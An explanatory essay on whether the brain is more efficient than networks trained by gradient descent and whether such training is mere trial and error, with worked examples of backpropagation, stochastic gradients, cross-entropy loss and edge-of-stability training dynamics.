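# Is the brain more efficient than networks trained by gradient descent, and is training just trial and error?

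## The two claims and the terms needed to judge them

Artificial neural networks are computer programs that recognise images, play games and write text. Their name and basic design come from the brain. In both, many simple units pass signals to one another, and the strengths of the connections largely determine what the whole system can do. A brain grows according to genes that natural selection has shaped over hundreds of millions of years, and experience then alters its connections. An artificial network usually starts with random connection strengths, and a procedure called gradient descent changes them little by little until the network does its task well.

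People who compare the brain with networks trained by gradient descent often make two claims. The efficiency claim is that the brain's evolved structure is more efficient than anything gradient descent produces. The trial-and-error claim is that training a network amounts to random trial and error.

### Who makes the claims, and why they go together

The Transmitter's column *What the brain can teach artificial neural networks* makes a version of the efficiency claim. The columnist credits 500 million years of evolution for the things animals do easily and machines do badly, such as stalking an antelope. The columnist also says that a toddler learns to speak from many orders of magnitude less data than a language model consumes, and that a conversation with ChatGPT draws at least 100 times the power of a whole human brain. The column describes the brain's "vastly greater efficiency", but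 its writer expects engineers to narrow the gap by copying the brain's methods. The sceptics in Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* hold the stronger view that training cannot match the brain at all. They believe evolution gave human minds some basic ingredient of intelligence that no amount of text will recreate.

Some people also doubt the weaker version. In *Supplement to “Why AI alignment could be hard”*, Cotra saw little evidence in 2021 that brains compute radically more efficiently than the networks of the day, and a bit of evidence pointing the other way.

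The trial-and-error claim appears in *Why does gradient descent matter?*, a page that accompanies Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They describe an AI's abilities as the work of a simple optimizer "tweaking a hundred billion numbers by trial and error". They want to show that no engineer chose the solution and that nobody understands its inner workings. This argument doesn't require the randomness that "trial and error" implies, because a calculation can also produce an answer that its operators never chose and cannot interpret.

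The two claims tend to be made together because the second seems to support the first. If training were blind trial and error, a network's structure would be an accident that happened to work, and only the brain would seem to have parts fitted to their purpose. We would then expect the brain to be more efficient.

The two claims need separate tests. Evolution, like training, is described as trial and error. The columnist at The Transmitter calls it an "extensive trial-and-error process", and *Direct-fit to nature* (Hasson, Nastase and Goldstein, 2020) calls it "a blind fitting process". If a blind process produced an efficient brain, then blindness alone cannot stop a network from being efficient. Showing that training is well directed would not prove that the resulting networks are efficient either, because a well-directed search can still settle on a wasteful design.

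### Neurons, synapses and weights

A neuron is a cell that carries signals. When other cells excite it enough, an electrical pulse runs down a long fiber called the axon, whose ends release chemicals that excite or inhibit the next cells. The junction where one neuron passes a signal to another is a synapse. Synapses vary in strength, and a brain learns in large part by strengthening some and weakening others.

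Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025) gives the usual figures for the human brain, 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections, but both are rough. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, argues that nobody can properly justify the neuron count and puts the plausible range at 61 to 99 billion. *Unraveling Brain Microcircuits, Dendritic Spines, and Synaptic Processing Using Multiple Complementary Approaches* puts the number of dendritic spines, the tiny outgrowths that receive most excitatory signals, at about 100 trillion in the cortex alone. The cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, holds only about 16 billion of the neurons, so the figure of 100 trillion connections is safest read as an order of magnitude.

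The units of an artificial network are also called neurons, but each just does a little arithmetic. Cotra's example network takes in three numbers, combines them in two middle neurons and gives out two numbers. Every connection has a weight, an adjustable number that sets the connection's strength and corresponds to the strength of a synapse. The network has six weights between the inputs and the middle neurons and four between the middle neurons and the outputs, so ten in all. Each neuron multiplies every number it receives by the weight on that connection, adds up the results, and passes the sum through a simple function. A common function leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

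Suppose the inputs are 1, 2 and 3, and the weights leading to one middle neuron are 0.5, −1 and 1. The sum is 0.5 − 2 + 3 = 1.5, and the neuron passes on 1.5. If the last weight were 0 instead of 1, the sum would be −1.5 and the neuron would pass on 0. Later neurons would then receive a different signal, though the rest of the program is the same. A network learns entirely through weight changes like this one.

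A large language model, the kind of network behind ChatGPT, has the same parts but far more of them. Transformer puts the typical size at hundreds of billions of weights, and *How a Pile of Random Numbers Learns to Talk*, from the engineer's newsletter Path to Staff, cites industry estimates in the trillions for the newest models. By those figures, a human brain has hundreds of synapses for every weight in a typical model, and perhaps only tens for every weight in the newest ones.

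The ratio is less informative than it looks because a weight is a single number, while a synapse's behaviour depends on chemistry and timing. According to Quanta Magazine, an artificial network needs five to eight layers to match the complexity of one biological neuron.

### Loss, training and inference

To improve a network, a computer needs a measure of the network's error, called the loss. Microsoft explains the loss as a single number for how far the network's answer is from the desired one. One simple loss is the squared error. If the right answer is 10 and the network gives 7, the loss is 3 × 3 = 9.

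Training means changing the weights to lower the loss on a set of examples. A language model starts with random weights and produces gibberish. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, it predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge amount of text, and the training program adjusts the weights after each batch of predictions. Inference means using the trained model with its weights fixed.

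Gradient descent is the rule for adjusting the weights. The gradient is a list of slopes, one for each weight. Each slope is the rate at which the loss would change if that weight changed slightly. Gradient descent moves all the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss, recalculates the slopes, and repeats.

A developer trains a model once but runs inference every time somebody uses it, so anyone comparing its efficiency with a brain's has to specify whether they mean training or inference. The distinction is harder to apply to brains, because people learn while doing. Buckman notes in *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution* that human learning does not seem to split into two phases.

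### Four meanings of "efficient"

"Efficient" always means getting more of something for less of something else. At least four costs come up in comparisons of brains and networks:

- Energy per task. This is the electricity or food energy that a system spends on one piece of work, such as naming the animal in a photograph.
- Experience needed to learn. Here one counts the examples, words or attempts that a learner goes through before it reaches a given level of skill. Researchers call this sample efficiency.
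- Computation needed to learn. This is the number of operations that go into the learning. It can differ between two learners with identical examples, since one may go through them once and the other many times.
- Performance for a given amount of wiring. The question is how well a system does with a fixed number of connections, or a fixed amount of space for them.

Wiring takes a lot of space and energy in an animal's brain. Nabil Imam of Georgia Tech, whose team compared brain regions across species, explains in SciTechDaily's *Scientists Just Challenged a 70-Year-Old Myth About the Human Brain* that limited space and energy keep a brain from expanding all its systems equally. Where one part of the limbic system is larger, its other parts tend to be larger too, and the neocortex tends to be smaller. An artificial network's connections are numbers in a computer's memory rather than physical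 wires of its own, so its "wiring" usually means the number of weights.

Some apparent disagreements disappear when energy, experience and computation are considered separately. The columnist at The Transmitter is referring to energy and experience, whereas Cotra's doubt is about computation, so both could be right.

One system can also do very well on one measure and badly on another. Ben Cowley of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory and his colleagues used data from macaque monkeys to model V4, a part of the visual system that responds to colours, textures and curves. KIOS's *Scientists make a pocket-sized AI brain with help from monkey neurons* (2026) reports that they began with 60 million variables, looked for redundant parts, and compressed the model to 10,000 variables with almost no loss of performance. The small model performs very well for its size, but it took more computation to make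 than the large one, because the team had to train the large model first and then compress it.

### Three meanings of "trial and error"

In its crudest sense, "trial and error" means blindly guessing whole solutions. One draws a complete set of weights at random, tests the network, and if it fails, draws a new set without using anything from the failed guess. Even Cotra's ten-weight network has ten billion possible sets of weights if each weight can take only ten values.

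Random variation followed by selection is more efficient than guessing from scratch each time, because it keeps what has worked so far. One makes many slightly altered copies of a network, tests them, keeps the best and alters those in turn. Natural selection also works this way. C. G. P. Grey's popular video *How Machines Learn* (transcript on VoiceTube) describes machine learning like this, with one robot that builds students at random and another that tests them, and only the best survive each round. Grey's shorter follow-up video, also on VoiceTube, calls this an older method. For deep learning (the training of networks with many layers), it replaces the builder with a robot that turns dials on a single student, one dial for each connection. Someone who watched only the main video could easily believe that training is just trial and error.

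The phrase can also mean trying outputs and learning from the score, which is what people ordinarily mean when they talk about learning to ride a bicycle by trial and error. In AI this is called reinforcement learning. The system tries something, receives a reward score, and changes so that rewarded outputs become more likely. Buckman mentions "trial-and-error interaction" when discussing reinforcement learning. The system does try different behaviours, but it does not follow that the changes to its weights are random.

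Some methods fall between these meanings. *Watch a Brain Learn* (Bhatia and Banerjee, 2026) presents a simulated creature with four neurons whose wiring is set by three numbers. Before each attempt to steer towards a light, the three numbers change slightly at random. If the attempt goes better than earlier ones, the wiring shifts in the direction of that change. The random variation is in the wiring, as in selection, but there is only one learner, and its score guides how the wiring changes.

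Many people are unsure whether standard training fits any of these descriptions. Microsoft's explainer notes that many beginners are confused about whether the weights are "randomly adjusted". Aalto University's *Training a neural network* compares training to a darts lesson. A student who hears only the score has to vary the throw and see what happens, while a coach who has measured the miss can call for a higher throw with less force. In this analogy, standard training resembles the coach. O'Reilly's *Neuroevolution* describes it as shifting the weights by "a principled mathematical formula". Cotra calls machine learning in general a search by trial and error, but she contrasts gradient descent with testing random tweaks because it calculates the most helpful tweak. The calculation relies on a procedure called backpropagation.

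Standard training does involve randomness. The starting weights are random, and so is the choice of examples at each step. Running through a million examples for every small adjustment would take too much computation, so the program estimates the slopes from a random handful, which is why engineers call the method "stochastic" gradient descent. An unsigned explainer, *Gradient Descent*, describes the result as a walk that heads roughly downhill but wobbles.

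Whether training is trial and error therefore depends on what chance does in it, rather than on whether chance is present. One way to find out is to imagine removing the chance. Without random numbers, blind guessing would have no guesses to test, and selection would have no variation to select from. Gradient descent would still compute a definite change at every step if it started from a fixed list of weights and computed the slopes on all the examples every time. Experiments would be needed to show whether its results would be better or worse than the noisy version's.

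### What counts as the brain's training

A brain gets its structure from evolution and then from learning. *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics* (2025) contrasts this with artificial networks, which often start training from a random state with no prior knowledge. Natural selection may already have built useful structures into a brain before it learns anything. (An inductive bias is a learner's tendency to favour some solutions over others before it sees any data.) "The brain versus training" can therefore refer to several different comparisons.

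In Quanta Magazine, the computational neuroscientist Leo Kozachkov asks whether the energy used to train the brain should include hundreds of millions of years of evolution or only one individual's lifetime. Estimates of how much experience the brain needs also depend on whether evolution is counted. A child learns to talk from a few years of speech if we count from birth, but the total is vast if we include the experience of the child's ancestors, and there is no agreed way to calculate it.

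Buckman proposes comparing gradient descent with evolution, and human learning with in-context learning, in which a trained model learns a task from the text it is given while its weights stay fixed. On this view, it is a mistake to compare a child's few years of learning with a model's pretraining, because the child's "pretraining" happened through evolution, long before birth.

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, gives a reason to be careful with that match by describing what happens in one generation. The animals together take many billions of learning steps over their lives, and everything they learned in this way is lost when they die. Differences in how many offspring they left slightly shift the balance of traits in the population. A newborn thus inherits very little of what its ancestors experienced, so counting all of that experience as part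 of the brain's training would overstate it, while counting none of it would treat the newborn's brain as a random network, which it is not.

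## How gradient descent works out which way to change each weight

Nobody can fix the point at which a brain's training begins. An artificial network's training is easier to pin down, because a computer repeats the same short routine many thousands of times, and for a small enough network one can do the sums on paper. The routine has four parts:

- Forward pass. The program puts an example into the network and works out the signals layer by layer until it reaches the output.
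- Loss. The program compares the output with the right answer and computes the loss.
- Backward pass. Starting from the loss, the program works back through the layers and computes a slope for every weight. This is backpropagation.
- Update. The program changes every weight a little, in the direction that its slope indicates.

The rule for the update is

w ← w − η·∂L/∂w

Here ∂L/∂w is the slope of the loss L for the weight w. The learning rate η (eta) is a small number that the developer chooses. The minus sign makes the weight go down when the slope is positive, because raising the weight would then raise the loss.

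*Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) made the backward pass famous, but the idea was older. *Automatic Differentiation in Machine Learning* (Baydin, Pearlmutter and colleagues, 2015) traces it to control engineers around 1960 and lists several people who later reinvented it independently.

### One training step by hand

Suppose a network has one input, x, and two weights, w1 and w2. It multiplies x by w1 to get a middle signal h, then multiplies h by w2 to get the output. Let x = 2, w1 = 1 and w2 = 0.5, and let the right answer be 3. The loss is ½(output − 3)², where the ½ only simplifies the slopes.

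In the forward pass, h = 1 × 2 = 2 and the output is 0.5 × 2 = 1. The output is too low by 2, so the loss is ½ × 4 = 2.

The backward pass uses the chain rule from calculus. If a affects b and b affects c, the rate at which c changes with a is the product of the two separate rates. Working back from the loss:

1. The slope of the loss with respect to the output is output − target = 1 − 3 = −2. A tiny increase in the output would lower the loss by about twice as much.
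2. The output is w2 × h, so it rises by h = 2 for each unit of w2. The slope for w2 is therefore −2 × 2 = −4.
3. The output also rises by w2 = 0.5 for each unit of h. The slope for h is −2 × 0.5 = −1.
4. Since h is w1 × x, it rises by x = 2 for each unit of w1. The slope for w1 is −1 × 2 = −2.

Both slopes are negative, so both weights should go up, w2 by twice as much as w1. With η = 0.1, w1 becomes 1 + 0.2 = 1.2 and w2 becomes 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9. The new output is 0.9 × 1.2 × 2 = 2.16, and the loss falls from 2 to about 0.35. A second step brings the output to about 2.98.

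The slopes determined which way to change each weight before either had moved, so the direction was not chosen at random or by trying out a change to see whether it would help.

In a larger network, each neuron feeds many others, and its effects on the loss add up. The online textbook *Neural Networks and Deep Learning* describes a weight's slope as a sum over every path from that weight to the loss. If ten layers of 100 neurons lie in between, there are 100¹⁰ paths, a one followed by twenty zeros. The backward pass avoids listing them by computing one slope for each neuron, as in line 3 above, and reusing it for every weight that leads into that neuron and every neuron in the layer before.

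Researchers call this kind of problem credit assignment, which means working out which connections were responsible for a good or bad result. *NoProp* (2025), which proposes a rival method, describes the backward signal as a way to decide how much each weight must change to reduce the error.

### What it costs to test the weights one at a time

One could also find the slopes by experiment. Raising w1 from 1 to 1.01 lowers the loss from 2 to 1.980, which implies a slope of about −2. With w1 back at 1, raising w2 from 0.5 to 0.51 lowers the loss from 2 to 1.960, which implies a slope of about −4. These estimates are nearly right, but they took three forward passes, one with the original weights and one for each changed weight. A network with d weights needs d + 1 passes. *Neural Networks and Deep Learning* gives the example of a network with a million weights, which would need a million and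 one forward passes for each training example, while backpropagation needs one forward pass and one backward pass.

A cruder method is to change one weight at random and keep the change if the network does better. Hinton, Srivastava and Swersky say in their lecture slides, *Neural Networks for Machine Learning*, that this idea occurs to everyone who knows about evolution, but that it is very inefficient. A change that helps with one example may hurt with others, so the program has to run a representative set of examples several times to decide about one weight. Towards the end of training, large changes nearly always make the network worse, because the weights must have the right values relative to one another. Hinton argues in the lecture that backpropagation is more efficient by a factor of the number of weights, which could be millions.

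Changing all the weights at once and measuring the loss doesn't make the method practical, because the changes to the other weights obscure the effect of any one of them. Averaging can recover each weight's effect, but it takes many trials. Hinton and his colleagues prefer to disturb the outputs of the neurons instead, because a network has far fewer neurons than weights. They estimate that backpropagation is still more efficient by a factor of the number of neurons.

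The textbook's rough estimate is that a backward pass takes about as much computation as a forward pass. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, counted the arithmetic operations and found that the backward pass usually takes about twice as many, with a range from one to three times. The small example shows why. At w2, the backward pass needed two products, one for the weight's slope and one to carry the slope back to h, while the forward pass needed only one. In the first layer, there is no need to carry the slope further back, so the two passes take the same amount of computation there.

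By Epoch AI's count, a full gradient takes about as much computation as three forward passes, however many weights there are. Testing a million weights one at a time would take over 300,000 times as much, so Hinton's factor is right to within a small constant.

Baydin and colleagues timed both approaches on a formula from physics with up to 50 variables. The figures below give the time to compute all the slopes, as a multiple of the time to evaluate the formula once.

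| Number of variables | Testing numerically | Backward pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 1.52 |
| 8 | 6.93 | 2.16 |
| 29 | 19.87 | 2.16 |
| 50 | 28.63 | 1.96 |

With a single variable, testing is faster than the backward pass. With 50 variables, it takes more than fourteen times as long, and language models have billions of weights.

Backpropagation uses extra memory because the backward pass needs the signals from the forward pass (the 2 that multiplied the slope for w2, for instance), so the computer must store them all until then. According to *Energy-Efficient Deep Learning Without Backpropagation* (2025), this storage grows with the network's depth and width and with the number of examples in the batch. *How to guess a gradient* (Singhal, Cheung and colleagues, 2023) cites a case in which a processor with enough memory to run a model with 30 billion weights could train one with only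 2.7 billion. This memory use is the main practical reason people keep looking for alternatives to backpropagation.

### Why a random direction hardly helps

A program could use fewer tests by changing all the weights at once by random amounts and running a single extra forward pass. It would then move the weights that way if the loss fell and the opposite way if it rose. Each step would take very little computation, and a small enough step would almost never increase the loss, because the program can always choose the better of the two directions.

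The trouble is that with many weights a random direction is almost at right angles to the gradient. To see why, write the direction as a list of d numbers, one for each weight, scaled so that their squares add up to 1. Its overlap with the gradient is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. A random direction favours no axis, so we may rotate the coordinates until the gradient lies along the first one. The overlap is then simply the first number in the list. The d squares add up to 1 and none of them is special, so each must average 1/d, and the typical size of the first number is

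√(1/d) = 1/√d

The same symmetry argument appears in the appendix of *Vision Hopfield Memory Networks for Image Recognition* (2026), and a proof in *ConMeZO* (2025) reaches the same order of magnitude by a different argument. *Beyond Backpropagation* (2024) gives the average overlap, ignoring the sign, as √(2/(πd)), or about 0.8/√d, for large d.

With 100 weights, the typical overlap is 0.1, which might be tolerable. With a billion weights, it is about 0.00003, so a very short step in a random direction lowers the loss by only about that fraction of what a step of the same length along the gradient would.

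Singhal and colleagues measured the overlap on a real network with six layers, each 1,024 neurons wide, which they trained to classify small colour photographs. The overlap averaged 0.0003, as the formula predicts for a network of that size (between 7 and 8 million weights). They also compared how far a single step lowered the loss, trying several step sizes for each method to keep the comparison fair. A step in the random direction lowered the loss about a millionth as much as a step using backpropagation, though the uncertainty on that figure is as large as the figure itself.

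Random steps do much worse than their overlap with the gradient suggests because the loss surface is curved. Nearly all of a random step goes sideways, so a step long enough to make real progress along the gradient also travels very far sideways, to places where the loss may be higher. The steps therefore have to be small. In *Learning curves for stochastic gradient descent in linear feedforward networks*, Werfel, Xie and Seung (2004) analysed a simple one-layer network and found that the largest usable learning rate shrinks in proportion to the number of dimensions in which noise is added. In the journal version, disturbing the neurons' outputs makes learning slower than gradient descent by a factor equal to the number of output neurons, and disturbing the weights makes it slower still. Singhal and colleagues cite a more general result, a slowdown proportional to the number of weights. Each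 random step takes little computation, but so many are needed that the total is about the same as for testing every weight.

Random tests reveal how steep the loss is, but they don't find the direction of the gradient, which training needs. *Randomized Forward Mode of Automatic Differentiation For Optimization Algorithms* (2023) shows that 50 tests give the square of the gradient's length to within about 20 per cent, however many weights there are.

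Singhal and colleagues made better guesses by using the fact that the slope for a weight is always the product of the incoming signal, which the program already knows, and the slope for the neuron it leads into. Guessing only the second factor leaves thousands of numbers to guess instead of millions. With this and similar tricks the overlap rose to about 0.03, a hundred times better, and one version reached over 95 per cent accuracy on its training photographs without backpropagation. It was still much slower than backpropagation, and the gap widened on harder tasks. The guesses improved because the researchers replaced part of the guessing with calculation, which gives some support to calculating the whole slope.

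### Where chance enters

Besides the random starting weights and the random choice of examples, many developers add chance through a technique called dropout.

In the two-weight example, any pair of weights whose product is 1.5 gives the right answer, and the starting weights affect which pair gradient descent reaches. From 1 and 0.5, it ends up at about 1.4 and 1.1. From −1 and −0.5, it ends up at about −1.4 and −1.1, which works equally well. From 0 and 0, the weights never change, because both slopes are exactly zero even though the loss is 4.5. A related problem occurs in larger networks. If all the neurons in a layer started with identical weights, they would receive identical slopes and stay identical throughout training. Random starting weights prevent this, and they also influence which of many possible solutions training reaches.

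Hinton and colleagues list dropout as one of the remedies for overfitting, in which a network learns accidental features of its training examples along with the real regularities. At each step, the program switches off a random selection of neurons so that the others can't depend on any particular one. The backward pass then computes the slopes for the remaining neurons. Many networks don't use dropout.

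The most important source of chance is the random batch of examples at each step. The full loss is the average of the losses on all N examples, so the full gradient is the average of the N single-example gradients:

g = (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_N)/N

If the program picks one example at random, with all N equally likely, the expected gradient is g₁ × 1/N + g₂ × 1/N and so on, which is the average gradient over all N examples. The average over a random batch has the same expected value. Statisticians call such an estimate unbiased, meaning that any single estimate can be wrong but the errors average out to zero.

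Suppose the small network has a second training example, with input 1 and target 0. At the original weights its output is 0.5, which is too high, and the slopes are +0.25 for w1 and +0.5 for w2. Averaging these with the first example's slopes, −2 and −4, gives the full gradient, −0.875 and −1.75. A batch of one example uses either the first example's slopes or the second's, with equal probability. Half of the draws therefore move the weights in the wrong direction, but the second example's slopes are only an eighth the size of the first's. Over many draws, the slopes average out to the full gradient. The noise shrinks with the square root of the batch size, so a batch of 100 examples has a tenth of the noise of a batch of one.

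An update from a single example can also move one weight the wrong way while reducing the overall error. Hinton and colleagues illustrate this with a diner who wants to work out the prices of fish, chips and ketchup from his total lunch bills. He first guesses 50 for each, but the true prices are 150, 50 and 100, so only his guess for chips is right. A lunch with two portions of fish, five of chips and three of ketchup costs 850, while his guesses predict 500. The update raises each guess by an amount proportional to the number of portions, giving 70, 100 and 80. The predicted total is now 880, which is much closer, but the guess for chips is now wrong. Updates from later lunches with different mixes will bring it back down.

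Gradient descent and random search can both use unbiased estimates of the gradient. Singhal and colleagues note that scaling a step in a random direction by the slope along that direction gives such an estimate. The two methods differ in how noisy their estimates are. *Randomized Forward Mode of Automatic Differentiation For Optimization Algorithms* shows that the variance of the random-direction estimate grows in proportion to d − 1, where d is the number of weights, so with a billion weights the noise is far larger than the gradient. The noise in a batch estimate depends on how much the gradients from different training examples differ, and adding weights does not in itself increase it. This noise can still be larger than the full gradient, especially late in training, when the gradients from different examples nearly cancel. But each batch gives a computed direction that lowers the loss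 on the examples in it.

### The limits of following the slope

A slope describes how the loss changes only very close to the current weights. Based on the slopes in the worked example, the first step should have lowered the loss by 0.2 × 2 + 0.4 × 4 = 2, to zero. It fell by only 1.65, because the slopes changed along the way. With η = 0.5 instead of 0.1, the weights would jump to 2 and 2.5, the output would be 10, and the loss would rise to 24.5, because the step would be far too long even though its direction was right. The gradient doesn't show how far it is safe to move, so developers find a good learning rate largely by experience and experiment. This part of training does involve some trial and error, but over a handful of settings rather than the billions of weights.

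Even when the slope is calculated exactly, the steepest way down can point well away from the best set of weights. Hinton and colleagues describe a loss shaped like a long narrow valley, where the steepest way down leads to the valley floor and hardly along it. Suppose the loss is 50a² + ½b², where a and b are the distances of two weights from their best values, and take a = 1 and b = 10. The gradient is (100, 10), and the direction of steepest descent is nearly 80 degrees off the straight line to the minimum. A learning rate of 0.01 corrects a in one step but reduces b by only 1 per cent per step. Many training programs therefore use a refinement such as Adam, which keeps running averages of past slopes and gives each weight its own step size. Epoch AI counts about 18 operations per weight for Adam's update and 2 for the plain rule, a small difference compared with the computation in the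 forward and backward passes.

Gradients can become very small or very large in deep networks because the chain rule multiplies one factor for every layer between a weight and the loss. If ten later weights in a chain are all 0.5, the slope for the first weight shrinks by a factor of about 1,000, and if they are all 2, it grows by about as much. *A Tutorial on Regression Analysis* (2025) describes these vanishing and exploding gradients as the fundamental limitation of backpropagation, and a reason why deep networks can be slow or unstable to train unless engineers add something to keep the gradients stable.

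The method also needs slopes to exist. *Preventing overfitting in deep learning using differential privacy* (2026) states the usual condition that each neuron's function must be differentiable, meaning that it has a definite slope everywhere. In practice, a few corners do no harm. The common function that turns negative sums into zero has a corner at zero, and programs just use a fixed value for the slope there. A loss that changes in jumps is a more serious obstacle. The number of misclassified photographs stays the same under almost any tiny change to the weights, so its slope is nearly always zero and doesn't show which way to change them. Developers have to train on a smoother measure that stands in for the one they care about.

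Lastly, gradient descent doesn't plan. It has no way to raise the loss now in order to reach a better region later, though noise or a step that is too long can do this by accident. Adam uses averages from earlier steps, but it doesn't calculate where later steps will lead either.

### In what sense the process is blind

People who call training "blind" often have these limits in mind. For example, *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks* describes the development of vision as "a blind fitting process" that adjusts huge numbers of parameters to the data without learning simple rules, and likens it to natural selection. Hasson and colleagues, whose idea it builds on, use "blind" of evolution in the same way. The description suits gradient descent. In the small network, the weights settled at about 1.4 and 1.1, although nothing in the procedure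 specifies that their product has to be 1.5. The program doesn't understand the solution, and with billions of weights the developers mostly don't either. This is also what Yudkowsky and Soares mean by "trial and error".

"Blind" can also mean lacking foresight. *More Thumbs Than Rules*, an article on the evolution of rationality, repeats an old comparison of evolution to a tinkerer "who does not know exactly what he is going to produce". Gradient descent also has no foresight beyond the next step.

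Researchers who study creativity use the word "blind" more strictly. *A Neurocognitive Framework for Human Creative Thought* describes their theory of "blind variation" followed by "selective retention", in which new ideas arise first and are then selected. Variation is totally blind if it has no connection with what selection will favour, and sighted to the extent that the two are coupled. The paper reports the view that human culture falls somewhere in between. By this definition gradient descent is not blind, because the program computes each change from its expected effect on the loss, with no pool of rejected candidates. Gradient descent therefore resembles natural selection in lacking foresight and understanding, but differs in how changes arise, since a mutation doesn't become more likely because it would help the animal that carries it.

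## What gradient descent optimises in pretraining and in reinforcement learning

Gradient descent adjusts a model to reduce its loss, so the result of training depends heavily on what the loss measures. Large language models usually go through two kinds of training with different losses. In pretraining, the loss compares each prediction with the token the writer used. In reinforcement learning, the model gets only a score for its own answer, not a better answer to learn from.

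### Predicting the next token

Ordinary text supplies its own right answers. In the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), each token serves as the label for the tokens before it. The model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, and the loss for that position is

loss = −ln p

where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that did come next. Researchers call this loss cross-entropy. If the model gave the right token a probability of 0.25, the loss is ln 4, or about 1.39. At 0.5 it would be 0.69, and at 1 it would be zero. The essay *bits per sample* imagines an untrained model that gives "blue" a probability of 0.001 per cent after the words "The sky is". The loss there would be about 11.5.

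A language model computes a score for each token and converts the scores into probabilities. If the right token has probability p, the slope of the loss with respect to its score is p − 1. The slope for any other token's score is that token's probability. Backpropagation carries these slopes back to the weights, and the update therefore raises the right token's score and lowers all the others, especially those of wrong tokens to which the model gave high probabilities. Training can make these corrections without having the model try the wrong tokens one by one.

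Most phrases can continue in more than one way. Suppose a phrase appears many times in the training text, followed by "blue" half the time, "green" a quarter of the time and "red" a quarter of the time. A model that gives the three words probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 has an average loss of 1.04, the lowest possible. A more confident model, with 0.8 for "blue" and 0.1 for each of the others, has a loss of 1.26, and a model that gives each word a third has a loss of 1.10. The average slope of the loss with respect to each word's score is the model's probability for that word minus the word's frequency after the phrase, so every slope is zero when the two match.

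The remaining 1.04 is irreducible loss, which comes from the unpredictability of the text itself. *bits per sample* gives the example of a sentence about Bob's favourite colour, which depends on who Bob is. Training still updates the model on whichever colour the writer named, and the essay argues that late in training this noise obscures much of what the model could still learn.

A model that matches the frequencies in its training text can still be wrong. If three-quarters of the pages on a subject repeat a myth, and nothing earlier on the page indicates whether it will, the loss is lowest when the model gives the myth a probability of 75 per cent. The loss doesn't measure usefulness either. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) points out that the internet is full of text of little value, such as the exact wording of a hasty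 comment. Those words count towards the loss as much as the words of a proof. Good prediction does require a lot of knowledge, since nobody can reliably predict the end of a chemistry problem without knowing some chemistry, but the model acquires that knowledge as a by-product of lowering the loss.

The loss also has no term for energy or for the number of connections, so two networks that predict equally well have the same loss even if one uses ten times the electricity. Natural selection does act on the energy that a brain uses, because an animal that needs less food may leave more offspring. If trained networks turn out to waste energy, that may be because the loss doesn't penalise it.

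### What the size of the steps adds

Usually many sets of weights have the same low loss. In the two-weight network of the worked example, the starting weights influenced which set training reached. The learning rate also influences which set training reaches.

Barrett and Dherin (2020), in *Implicit Gradient Regularization*, worked out this second influence. They compared gradient descent with an ideal process that moves in infinitely small steps and corrects its direction all the time. A real step keeps to one direction for its whole length, so it leaves the ideal path wherever the path bends. To a first approximation, the deviation is the same as if the program were lowering a slightly different loss:

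L + (η/4)·‖∇L‖²

‖∇L‖² is the sum of the squared slopes. The extra term penalises steep places and grows with the learning rate η, although the program doesn't explicitly include it.

Barrett and Dherin tested this on a network of the same form as the earlier two-weight example. In that example, the slopes at the starting weights of 1 and 0.5 are −2 and −4, and their squares add up to 20. With η = 0.1, the extra term is 0.5, compared with a loss of 2. Infinitely small steps would take the weights to 1.39 and 1.08. Steps with η = 0.1 take them to 1.36 and 1.11, which are just as accurate but slightly closer to equal, with a slightly smaller sum of squares. Barrett and Dherin also found that larger learning rates led to smaller weights in their version. In networks that classify images, larger rates led to flatter regions of the loss surface, where the error on new images was lower. *On the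 Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2021) extended the analysis to training on random batches.

The formula holds only for moderate steps, and later work has shown that training often leaves that range. Whether a step is too large depends on the sharpness, which is the curvature of the loss surface in its most curved direction. For a loss of ½Sx², the sharpness is S, and each step with learning rate η multiplies x by 1 − ηS. If η = 0.01 and S = 150, x changes sign and halves at every step, so it converges to zero. If S = 250, x changes sign and grows by half at every step, so it diverges. The threshold is a sharpness of 2/η, which is 200 here.

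Training can cross that line and still succeed. In *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024) trained an image network with η = 0.01, which puts the line at a sharpness of 200. The sharpness reached 200 at around step 2,900. The weights then began to bounce from side to side in growing swings, and the loss went up. Training then moved to a region where the sharpness was below 200 again, and the swings died down rather than diverging. This cycle repeated for the rest of the run, while the loss fell in the long term. Researchers call this regime the edge of stability.

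The two-weight network can do the same. The weights 3 and 0.5 give the right answer, but the sharpness there is 37, above the limit of 20 for η = 0.1. If training starts nearby, at 3 and 0.51, the output is 3.06 and the loss is only 0.002. The next three outputs are 2.84, 3.44 and 1.83. The loss climbs to almost 26 before it falls, and after about a dozen steps the weights settle near 1.13 and 1.32, where the sharpness is 12. With a much smaller learning rate, they would have stopped at 3 and 0.5. Both solutions have zero loss, but the larger learning rate prevented training from settling at the sharper one.

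The bouncing corrects itself because the curvature varies across the loss surface. When the weights swing by a distance x across a valley, the slopes on the two sides mostly cancel. The remaining gradient includes the term ½x²·∇S, where S is the sharpness, so gradient descent also reduces S. Larger swings reduce S faster, until the valley is wide enough for the swings to shrink.

Cohen and colleagues average out the swings to get a smooth path, which they call the central flow. It follows the gradient of the loss plus ½σ²·∇S, where σ² is the average squared size of the swings. Only one value of σ² keeps the sharpness S from rising past 2/η, so they can calculate it instead of measuring it. Their derivation is informal, but the central flow closely predicted the long-run course of training for several kinds of network. They also found that Barrett and Dherin's formula slightly improves the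 prediction while training is stable but fails at the edge of stability.

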